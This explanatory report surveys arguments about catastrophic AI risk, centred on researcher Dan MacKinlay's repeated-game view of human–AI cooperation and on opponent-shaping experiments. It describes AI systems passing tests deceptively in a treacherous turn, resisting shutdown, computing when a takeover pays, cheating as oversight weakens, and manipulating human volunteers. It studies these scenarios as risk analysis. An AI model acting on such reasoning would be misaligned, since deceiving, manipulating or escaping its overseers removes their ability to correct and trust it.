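# Dan MacKinlay on the arguments for and against catastrophic AI risk

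## MacKinlay's notebook and the arguments it responds to

Dan MacKinlay is an Australian research scientist at CSIRO, the country's national science agency. He works on machine learning for the sciences and on AI safety. He keeps a public research notebook at danmackinlay.name and also writes on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where much of the argument about catastrophic AI risk takes place. People there disagree about whether AI systems more capable than humans could cause harm on a vast scale, how that might happen, and how soon anyone needs to act.

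According to CSIRO's *Research Scientists and Postdocs*, MacKinlay took degrees in applied mathematics and geography at the Australian National University, a master's in statistics at ETH Zürich and a doctorate at UNSW Sydney on stochastic simulation. He then joined a groundwater team to experiment with neural networks that stand in for physical models. His CSIRO staff profile gives his field as "model inversion", which means working out the inputs that produced a complicated simulation's outputs. On LessWrong, he lists his professional interests as AI, science, "AI4Science" and "Safety4AI", and he and Jess Riedel are managing editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue. Alignment, in this literature, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. CSIRO, his employer, has also taken up the subject. *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally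 become a reality* (CSIRO, 2026) opens by warning that alignment cannot depend on a single AI becoming perfectly trustworthy.

The notebook, described in his staff profile as a "research notes blog", is a collection of working notes that MacKinlay revises as he goes. A researcher may write out an argument to understand it, save a link without agreeing with it, or leave a page alone for years after changing his mind. A passage is therefore fairly good evidence of what MacKinlay was considering when he last edited the page, but it doesn't reliably show his settled view. He also works through ideas in forum comments, and in one thread he coins a term for a model of his own and says he will try to find time to revisit it.

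This account of MacKinlay's views is based on what he has published outside the notebook: a statement of concern for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies; a LessWrong post on game theory adapted from the notebook; other posts and comments on the forums; and the announcements of the Alignment Journal. His statement, on the institute's *Dan Mackinlay* page, names none of the three writers whose arguments dominate the debate: Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The report summarizes their arguments next because readers need them to see where his fit in the debate, but the summaries don't represent his reading of those writers.

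### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a vast scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably rebuild. If eight billion people lived comfortably but had permanently lost any say over their future, that would count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died.

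Unlike a catastrophe that people survive and can learn from, an existential one happens at most once, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases. Those who worry about it have to reason from premises, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

Many of these arguments also involve superintelligence, which in *Superintelligence FAQ* means a mind much more intelligent than any human.

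### Bostrom and the treacherous turn

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, reduce the best-known argument to a few steps. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power their goals require, so AIs will mostly control the future and will direct it in ways that are bad for people. Grace and Young list Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano among those who have discussed this argument favourably, though Young is only 80% confident that each person listed endorsed it when quoted. The three differ over how the disaster would arrive.

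Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends, which does not determine what those ends are. A very capable system might aim to cure disease or to make as many paperclips as possible, and nobody can assume that greater intelligence will make it kind.

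He then argues that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged, gets better at reasoning, and acquires money, energy and materials. The paperclip maker would have reason to resist a shutdown once it worked out that it can't make paperclips while switched off, even if it had no hatred of people or instinct for survival. If people and a much more capable agent need the same resources, people lose the competition for them.

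The obvious reply is to test the system first and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and turns against people once that pays. A weak agent with bad goals does best by passing the tests, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence:

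odds that the system is safe, after a clean test = odds before the test × P(clean test | safe) ÷ P(clean test | unsafe)

Suppose a safe system passes each test 99% of the time and an unsafe one that misbehaves openly passes 50% of the time. Ten independent passes then multiply the odds that a system is safe by more than 900. If the unsafe system can detect what the tests are for and also passes 99% of the time, even ten thousand passes leave those odds unchanged.

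This strong result depends on strong assumptions. The unsafe system has to recognise when it is being tested, value a later reward enough to forgo a present one, and pretend to be safe without ever slipping. A system good at only some of these would fail some tests as it became more capable, and its developers would see it fail. People can investigate whether systems pass through such a stage and whether developers respond properly when they do. MacKinlay's own game-theoretic work is relevant to the second condition, the trade-off between present and later rewards.

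Bostrom has also discussed favourably what Grace and Young call the second species argument. It holds that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognition and coordination, and that advanced AI would amount to a species superior in both, so it would come to dominate humans. MacKinlay's statement for the Future of Life Institute contains a similar ecological comparison.

### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

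Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, accepts most of Bostrom's premises and adds a claim about engineering. He set it out in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail: early aircraft crashed, investigators found out why, and designers changed the next model. Yudkowsky argues that this method breaks down for a system powerful enough to kill everyone, since a failure leaves nobody to make the correction. Alignment has to work on the first critical try. The argument runs roughly like this:

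1. Above some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals can kill everyone or take control for good.
2. Developers can test their methods safely only on systems below that level.
3. Methods that work below it may fail above it, because a stronger system has options, and meets situations, that the weaker one never had.
4. A careful developer cannot escape the problem by holding back, because somebody less careful will reach the same level soon afterwards.

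The argument depends mostly on the gap between the systems developers can test and the system that matters. Yudkowsky supports it with a comparison to natural selection, which "trained" humans only to pass on their genes. For most of history, human desires served that end well enough, but once people understood their situation and had the technology, they invented contraception. A training process can thus produce behaviour that looks right during training but comes from goals that lead to different behaviour in new conditions.

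Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the same institute, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They stress that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Engineers specify a training procedure and adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody knows in detail what the numbers do. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore conclude that governments should agree to halt the race to superintelligence. Their claim about the danger is much stronger than Bostrom's. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that disaster is a plausible default that people might avert with enough work, while Soares and Yudkowsky think this work has little chance of succeeding in the time available.

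In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there is such a thing as a first critical try, but he denies that researchers can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The two claims are easy to confuse, and the pessimism depends mostly on the one he rejects. If weaker systems deceive their developers in small ways, researchers can study the deception and test remedies on it. Yudkowsky replies that those remedies will be suited to weaker systems. How far a fix carries over from one generation of systems to the next is partly an empirical question, and neither side can settle it by argument alone.

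### Christiano and the gradual loss of control

Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, described a different kind of disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019). The disaster in its first half requires neither a sudden attack nor a single AI with a plan.

The argument starts from how machine learning works. Developers can train a system towards whatever they can measure, and better technology achieves the measured target more effectively. But much of what people care about is hard to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than all crimes. A company can track whether customers say they are satisfied, and an adviser can be scored on whether clients find the advice persuasive. The measure and the real aim improve together under weak optimisation but stop doing so under heavy optimisation, because the easiest way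 to lower reported crime, for example, may be to discourage reporting.

People notice such failures and patch them with better measures, which works for a while. Christiano worries that the patches are themselves proxies, that the systems become harder to understand, and that organisations that hand decisions to AI systems outcompete those that don't. Human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete with systems optimised for the proxies, and nobody can identify the day humans lost control. The second half of the essay describes a more violent possibility. Training may favour systems that seek influence, because doing so helps them score well, and a shock such as a war could then set off many failures at once.

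Grace and Young set out a related argument, "loss of control via inferiority", and cite Christiano among those who have discussed it favourably. They illustrate it with the coronation of Henry VI, since a child monarch has official power but struggles to act in his own interest when his advisers are so much more competent. They counter that people already avoid domination by companies, which are more competent than individuals, by keeping track of which to trust and making them compete for custom, and that people could treat AI systems the same way. This is a fair point about products whose quality customers can judge, but it helps less where nobody can measure trustworthiness, because the systems would then compete on seeming trustworthy.

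Some researchers have tried to formalise the worry about proxies as theorems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a manuscript under review at the Alignment Journal, models an agent whose training guarantees that its values satisfy some proxy condition before it optimises the world. It identifies conditions on human values and on the proxy's accuracy under which developers would deploy an agent that drives expected human value below a catastrophic threshold. The manuscript favours designs that limit how hard the system optimises over relying on training alone. Christiano sits on the journal's advisory board, which gives him and MacKinlay a working connection but doesn't indicate whether they agree.

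### Doubts about the chain of premises

Each of these arguments is a chain, and critics attack it link by link. Grace and Young collect the main objections. It is unclear that AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people. There are many forms of power, and an advantage in competence may not beat all the others in the end. Corporations are also capable agents with goals of their own, so anyone who makes the argument owes an explanation of why corporations have not ended humanity. (One possible explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse or resign.)

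The second species argument receives harsher criticism. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them. Human dominance may owe more to culture and accumulated tools than to individual brains. Powerful countries have mostly not wiped out weaker ones, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. The elephant example counts only against a version of the argument that rests on intelligence alone, because the premise also includes coordination. The point about culture is a stronger objection, though it leaves open what happens when AI systems can draw on the whole written record.

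Even someone who finds each step likely should be careful about accepting the conclusion. If four successive steps each have a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. At 40% each, it is under 3%. Small disagreements about the steps therefore become large ones about the risk, which partly explains why informed people's estimates differ so much.

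Defenders can reply that there are many chains and only one has to hold. If ten independent arguments each had a 5% chance of describing a real disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. But Grace and Young warn in a footnote that their ten arguments often concern the same scenarios or draw on the same evidence. If all ten described a single scenario, the total would still be 5%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and we can't determine it by counting arguments.

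Grace and Young report that in surveys of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters, the median member often gives human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of about 0.4% to 5%. They also say that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. The surveys show that concern is not confined to a fringe, but they do little to settle how large the risk is.

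A critic who refutes one line of argument may also be too quick to stop worrying. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever escapes control. Many people find a rogue AI implausible, he says, and mistakenly dismiss existential risk along with it. On his view, a perfectly obedient system could still help somebody make a weapon that ends civilisation. A different objection applies to this argument, which is that technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI, or that people may build them and never use them.

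### Institutions as a brake

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), question the worldview behind the premises. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned buildings, workflows and jobs around the new power source. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of AI. Researchers may improve methods quickly, but firms then have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their rules, which takes longest where mistakes can kill people.

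Kapoor and Narayanan separate intelligence from power, and argue that nobody gives a system control of something important until it has proved reliable in less important uses. If so, there would be many tries, most of them small. This bears directly on the treacherous turn and the first critical try. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and they prefer policies that make society resilient to all kinds of failures over policies that try to keep the technology in a few hands.

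They updated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overturn society and people content with existing institutions. They grant that capabilities will keep rising fast and that AI may automate AI research, but they don't conclude that superintelligence must follow. They also point to a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. Their central claim is still, as in 2025, that human and organisational change will determine how quickly the effects arrive. They therefore argue that institutions need reform, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

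The claim has force against Bostrom and Yudkowsky if an AI system needs people's permission to gain power. They reply that a capable agent with hostile goals would not wait for a procurement process, because it could copy itself, steal money or persuade individuals. Automated AI research is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, because a laboratory can adopt its own systems without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their rules. Christiano's scenario poses a different problem for them, because in it people lose control through slow adoption, with each step justified by AI's good record on the available measures.

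## MacKinlay's stated reasons for concern

In his Future of Life Institute profile, MacKinlay says he cares about AI existential safety partly because he wants to go on living. He also thinks nothing in history has mattered more than creating intelligences equal to or greater than our own, because more cognitively powerful organisms have had the potential to reshape whole ecosystems. He adds that AI would arrive in a world more tightly connected than any before it. He warns that people must be very careful if they don't want to go the way of the megafauna, the large animals that died out in many places after humans arrived.

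He gives no probability or date. He calls AI "likely" to be the greatest disruption so far, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will likely cause extinction. His personal reason is fear for his own survival, so he presumably thinks the danger could come within his lifetime. He may well have a forecast that he didn't include in two short answers on a profile page.

### The megafauna analogy

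Researchers still disagree about how much the climate contributed to the loss of giant kangaroos in Australia or mammoths in the Americas. The cause is clearer in New Zealand, where the moa, a group of large flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries of people settling there.

The analogy is good evidence for one claim, that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without meaning to. Suppose a population of 100,000 large, slow-breeding animals can grow by at most 2% a year, and hunters kill 4% a year. The population then shrinks by 2% a year and falls to one animal in about 570 years. The hunters don't have to hate the animals, and the decline might be hard to notice over a single lifetime. Bostrom's paperclip maker could harm people in much the same way.

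The historical record is weaker evidence that greater intelligence generally reshapes ecosystems. Chimpanzees and dolphins are clever but have reshaped very little, while cyanobacteria, which have no brains, oxygenated the atmosphere. MacKinlay allows for some of this by writing only of a "potential" to reshape ecosystems. But the evidence then rests largely on one species, and Grace and Young's doubts about whether human dominance came from individual brains apply here too.

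The analogy may also fail because people make AI. Mammoths had no say in whether humans entered Siberia, but companies and governments can decide whether to train a system, who may use it and when to withdraw it. They can also try to choose its goals. Dogs might be a closer comparison, since people bred their ancestors for tameness, although nobody has yet bred an animal smarter than its breeder. This control is a real advantage over the mammoths, but it helps less if developers can't tell what goals their training has produced or if a competitor will release the system anyway, and the analogy can't settle whether either is true.

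Not all evolutionary reasoning points towards disaster. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AI would use its power against people.

In his answer about research, MacKinlay says he wants to find out how powerful models might be encouraged to "co-evolve" with humans, and he uses game theory to describe when that could work. There is a similar idea in a common explanation for why Africa kept more of its megafauna than most other continents did, though MacKinlay doesn't mention Africa. On that explanation, African animals had time to adapt because they lived alongside humans and their ancestors while these slowly became better hunters.

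### Repeated games between people and AI

MacKinlay thinks people and AI can find "arbitrarily good Nash equilibria" as long as they can play repeated games against each other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But in a one-shot game, he argues, a dominant agent has no reason not to defect.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, people cooperate by leaving an AI running and supplying it with resources, and defect by restricting it. The AI cooperates by doing honest work and defects by cheating. The first number in each cell below is people's payoff, and the second is the AI's.

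| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| People cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people cooperate, the AI gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If people defect, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection pays either way, and the same holds for people, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The second half of MacKinlay's claim is therefore correct for this game. (It is just as true of an agent that isn't dominant. Dominance matters because it makes a game one-shot, by removing the other side's chance to respond.)

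Repetition changes the result because a player can now lose something later by defecting today. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. Call it δ. Suppose people cooperate until the AI first defects and then defect for ever. An AI that always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

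An AI that defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + ... = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the AI defects. If people face the same payoffs and the AI punishes them in the same way, the same threshold applies to them.

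This is a special case of the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than they could secure alone. The game must have no known last round. Otherwise, both players would defect in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards, and then they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

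If the AI's temptation is a takeover worth 100 instead of 5, the threshold rises to (100 − 3) ÷ (100 − 1) = 97/99, or about 0.98. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 in effect looks about two rounds ahead, and one at 0.98 looks about fifty. For a prize of 1,000, it would need to look about five hundred rounds ahead. So enough patience can in principle outweigh any finite temptation, which is the hopeful part of MacKinlay's claim.

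"Arbitrarily good" is still too strong, because the players in this game can't both average more than 3, however patient they are. MacKinlay may have meant that patient players can get as close as they like to the best outcome the game allows, which the folk theorem supports.

The theorem also permits much worse outcomes, so something other than repetition has to select the good ones. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate. Other equilibria are lopsided. Suppose people always cooperate while the AI cheats in 60% of rounds, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. People then average 1.2 and the AI averages 4.2. People would get only 1 if they rebelled, so the arrangement is stable if both sides are patient enough. *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) uses simulated, unbearably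 hot places to illustrate that repeated games can have extremely bad equilibria.

### When the AI can end the game

A more serious problem with the 0.98 threshold is that it assumes people can still hold the AI to a payoff of 1 in every round after it takes over. A successful takeover would presumably remove that ability. If the AI gets 100 at once and 5 in each later round, no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile.

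Patience can even make a takeover more likely. Suppose an AI that fights loses 20 in the first round and then gains 5 every round after that, forever. An AI with a discount factor below 0.92 would rather keep cooperating for 3 a round, while a more patient one would accept the initial loss and take over.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model of this kind. An AI earns a reward r in each round, discounts future rewards by a factor δ per round, and faces a probability p per round that people will permanently switch it off. It can escape their control for good by giving up a one-time amount of reward, C. If it always complies, it expects a total of r ÷ (1 − δ(1 − p)). If it takes over immediately, it expects δr ÷ (1 − δ) − C. With δ = 0.99 and p = 1%, compliance is worth about 50r and takeover 99r − C, so the AI gains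 by taking over if C is below about 49r. With δ = 0.5 and the same p, complying is better even if C is zero.

If people never switch the AI off (p = 0), compliance is worth 100r and the AI loses by fighting. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the AI's only motive for a takeover in Saklakov's model, whereas the threat of punishment sustains cooperation in MacKinlay's repeated game. The two results are compatible because a threat deters an AI only if the AI can't escape it, and otherwise provokes the AI to fight. Saklakov also proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who foresee the attempt will try to shut the AI down first.

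Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, and the conclusion depends heavily on this. If a failed attempt led to shutdown with no further reward, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile for the AI in the same example only if its chance of success were above about 51%. Security that kept the chance well below that would restore the AI's reason to comply. The dispute over MacKinlay's claim is therefore largely about how long people can keep such security working against an increasingly capable system.

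Another way out is to change the payoffs so that the AI prefers living with people to dominating them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes a game in which mutual cooperation brings more than dominance does. An AI that expected people to cooperate would then have no temptation to defect. But the paper also lists conditions that present AI development fails to meet: even developers can't read an AI's goals, an AI has no reason to believe that people are looking after its welfare, and it has no means of dealing with people who defect. The paper adds that people can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses them. The proposal therefore depends on whether a much more capable AI would still gain from human cooperation.

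### The critical try and the gradual loss of control

MacKinlay doesn't compare his claim with Yudkowsky's or Christiano's, but his distinction between one-shot and repeated games helps to show where they differ.

Yudkowsky's first critical try is a one-shot game after many harmless rounds, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would cooperate in all the harmless ones. MacKinlay's claim applies only "as long as" the two sides can play repeated games, and Yudkowsky would say that this condition fails just when people need it.

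The approach of that moment could also disrupt the earlier rounds. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein (2025), uses a model from political science in which two sides can divide resources or fight over them, and fighting destroys some of the resources. Peace therefore leaves more to share, but the sides may still fight if one is growing stronger.

In a simple example, humans and AIs divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and a war destroys a fifth of it. If humans have an 80% chance of winning today, and the winner keeps what remains in both rounds, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them. If they wait until their chance has fallen to 20%, they can demand only 0.16 in the second round. Even if the AIs gave them the whole pot in the first round, they would finish with 1.16, so they do better by attacking early. AIs that foresee this have a reason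 to strike first. The AIs could avert the war by promising to remain generous, but nobody could enforce the promise. Goldstein thinks an off-switch raises the same difficulty, because an AI that accepts one is agreeing to become weaker.

He limits the analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models apply no more to AIs beyond that range than to humans who step on ant-hills. If so, MacKinlay's repeated game describes a period that may end, and Goldstein's proposals to measure AI capabilities better and cap their growth would be ways to prolong it.

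In Christiano's gradual loss of control, the game continues, but people get worse at noticing when the AI cheats and so can't punish it. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to the AI. Suppose it instead cheats in every round until people catch it, after which they punish it for ever. If the chance of being caught is one in five per round, cheating is worth about 24, and the AI does better to cooperate. If the chance is one in ten, cheating is worth about 31. A modest decline in people's ability to check the AI's work is therefore enough to make cheating the better choice, even without a takeover or an obvious last round.

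MacKinlay has at least considered this kind of decline. A December 2025 copy of his notebook's front page, *Welcome to Dan's brain*, lists a page on AI disempowering humans. The one-line summary of that page describes AI replacing human labour, cognition and culture, with feedback loops and institutional lock-in making the change hard to reverse. This shows he is interested in the scenario, but not how likely he thinks it is.

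### Game theory and singular learning theory

In the same statement, MacKinlay presents game theory as a complement to technical work such as singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. The theory uses the geometry of a neural network's best-fitting solutions to explain how well the network generalises to new data.

Yudkowsky's contraception example shows why safety researchers care about generalisation. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and so affect a network's internal structure only indirectly. Zachary Furman hopes technical research can do for AI what thermodynamics did for steam power, which was unreliable and dangerous until people understood it. He has used singular learning theory to develop tools for examining what goes on inside a model.

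MacKinlay gives three reasons for also working on game theory. First, game theory is "somewhat agnostic" about how an agent's inference algorithm works, so a result about incentives might survive a change in how developers build AI. Second, it deals with action, whereas a theory of generalisation needn't include anyone who responds to what the system does. Third, he thinks the approach is somewhat under-explored and that he may have "positive alpha" in it, a finance term for an edge over the market. He calls this work one part of a larger strategy.

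The threshold calculation shows why he would want both. We can use game theory to calculate that an AI needs a discount factor of 0.98 to resist a certain temptation, but not to determine whether a particular network has one, or whether it pursues stable goals at all. Those questions depend on what training produces, which MacKinlay has also proposed studying. The notebook's front page lists a failed application for funding to change careers. One of the application's two research plans was to estimate the local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of a network's effective complexity, with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who explains the theory in episode 31 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024).

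## A model of manipulation, betrayal and conflict between AIs

The folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist for patient players, but not that a system trained by trial and error will find one. MacKinlay takes up that problem in *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, his LessWrong post on game theory. Opponent shaping is a learning method in which an agent accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. MacKinlay thinks it can give existing worries about AI, such as manipulation and the treacherous turn, a firmer basis. He isn't mainly trying to add new threats or change how seriously readers take the old ones.

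He calls himself "an ML guy, but not an RL guy", meaning he works on machine learning but doesn't specialise in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. He wrote the post to educate himself and tells readers to expect errors and report them. The post contains some errors, and a few affect the argument.

### How one learner shapes another

Two ordinary reinforcement learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma almost always end up defecting. Each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment that it can't influence. Defecting earns more in any single round, so both drift towards it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, measured this in a game where each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round.

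Their alternative, LOLA, makes an agent anticipate its opponent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how the agent and its opponent play, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the agent's expected long-run reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent adjusts it to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the opponent to take. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose behaviour that teaches the opponent to cooperate. Two LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06, and 81% of the time they learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, compared with about 21% for independent learners.

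MacKinlay explains that LOLA was hard to use because it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and are noisy to estimate, and because the agent has to see all of its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues did test a version that estimates those parameters from the opponent's behaviour, but it cooperated less reliably. MacKinlay explains LOLA's extra term correctly in words, but his formula swaps the two players' value functions, which produces a term that Foerster and colleagues chose to leave out. He says that ChatGPT o3 checked his mathematics.

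Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get much the same effect. Their agent learns from a modified score:

A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

- t is the current round, and k runs over the earlier ones.
- A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage in round t: how much better its long-run prospects are, given what both players just did, than they are on average from that situation. A²ₜ is the same quantity for the opponent.
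- γ is the discount factor, written δ in the earlier calculations.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own past advantages, with older rounds counting for less.
- β measures how sharply the opponent's choices respond to differences in what those choices are worth to it.
- A\*ₜ replaces A¹ₜ in the ordinary learning rule. If it is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

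Suppose βγ is 0.5 and the agent does the opponent a favour worth −0.5 to the agent and +1 to the opponent. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the favour scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and the agent learns to do it again. If they add up to −2, the favour scores −0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) × 1 = −1.5. An ordinary learner would score it at −0.5 in both cases and learn to stop. Agents trained with the modified score played something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although nobody had programmed them to.

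For their method, Duque and colleagues assume that the opponent learns to maximise its own reward and picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to the opponent. MacKinlay adds that the agent must see the opponent's actual rewards and estimate its advantages well enough, and he notes that nobody has defined "well enough".

He also overstates one result. He describes two shaping agents that persuade five others to conserve in Commons Harvest, a game where players who pick too many apples destroy the bushes. But according to the caption he reproduces from Duque and colleagues, five copies of the trained agent played against two exploiters. Showing that cooperation survives a greedy minority is useful, but it is a weaker result than showing that a cooperative minority can convert everyone else.

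### Agents that steered real people

As far as MacKinlay knows, nobody has tested opponent shaping on humans under that name. He relies instead on a related experiment from Data61, part of his employer, CSIRO. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people doing simple tasks and trained a small neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to steer this simulated person, and tested the agent on new volunteers online.

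| Task | People behind the simulation | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the agent's target square 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key except on rare signals | 770 | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the signals came in random order |
| Investing with a partner for ten rounds | 232 | 209 with a selfish agent, 155 with a fair one | The selfish agent earned more than a random partner or the fair agent, and the fair agent narrowed the gap in earnings |

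In the first task, the agent had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make volunteers prefer one by giving it more rewards. It placed the target's rewards where volunteers were likely to find them, and "burned" the other square's rewards on turns when volunteers were unlikely to choose it. Burning hid these rewards from the volunteers. The agent gave up nothing, because it scored whenever someone picked the target, so MacKinlay is wrong to describe burning as the agent giving up a high reward of its own to hide the pattern.

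The investment task is closer to what people fear from AI. In each round, the volunteer received 20 units and could share some with the agent. The experimenters tripled the shared amount, and the agent decided how much to return. The selfish agent repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair agent used the same kind of influence to even out the two players' earnings, so whether people gained or lost depended on the agent's objective.

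Volunteers earned only 40 cents plus a cent for each reward or unit, and people may be harder to steer when more depends on the decision. But the agents could influence the volunteers only through rewards or the order of signals, and an AI that can talk to people has many more ways to influence them.

### Manipulation as unequal modelling ability

MacKinlay wants to turn the fear that an AI will manipulate its operators into something researchers can measure. He proposes two quantities they could vary. One is β, which he interprets as how much an agent cares about influencing its opponent, and the other is how accurately the agent models that opponent. He expects an AI to model a person better than the person models it, because it can represent the person in detail, rehearse against that model millions of times and search a long record of past interactions.

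His reading of β doesn't match the derivation, where β describes the opponent's responsiveness, not the agent's motives. A programmer can still set β by hand, but an agent with a high β assumes its opponent is easy to influence. Raising β in an experiment would therefore confound a stronger attempt to manipulate with a different belief about the target.

There is better evidence for the second quantity. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The agent trained on human data got only 55.2% against the same algorithm. With the simulated human as the opponent, the agent trained on Q-learning got 58.1% and the agent trained on human data got 76.4%. Measured from the 50% baseline, the agent with the wrong model of its opponent had less than a third as much influence as the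 agent with the right one in both cases.

A greater ability to shape an opponent's learning can also turn mutual benefit into exploitation. Foerster and colleagues found that a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners do together. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built a stronger shaper, M-FOS, which plans across a hundred of its opponent's learning steps, while LOLA looks only one step ahead. In the same game, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the ordinary learner −2.14, which is worse than the learner would have done if both had always defected.

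Language models can also shape how other models learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents, both built on the small open model Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The researchers then gave one agent a running count of both players' moves across five successive games and updated it only after all five. Its opponent saw only the previous round and was updated after each game. The better-informed agent learned to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken (where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve) and in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict. In games that reward coordination, shaping raised the agents' combined payoff.

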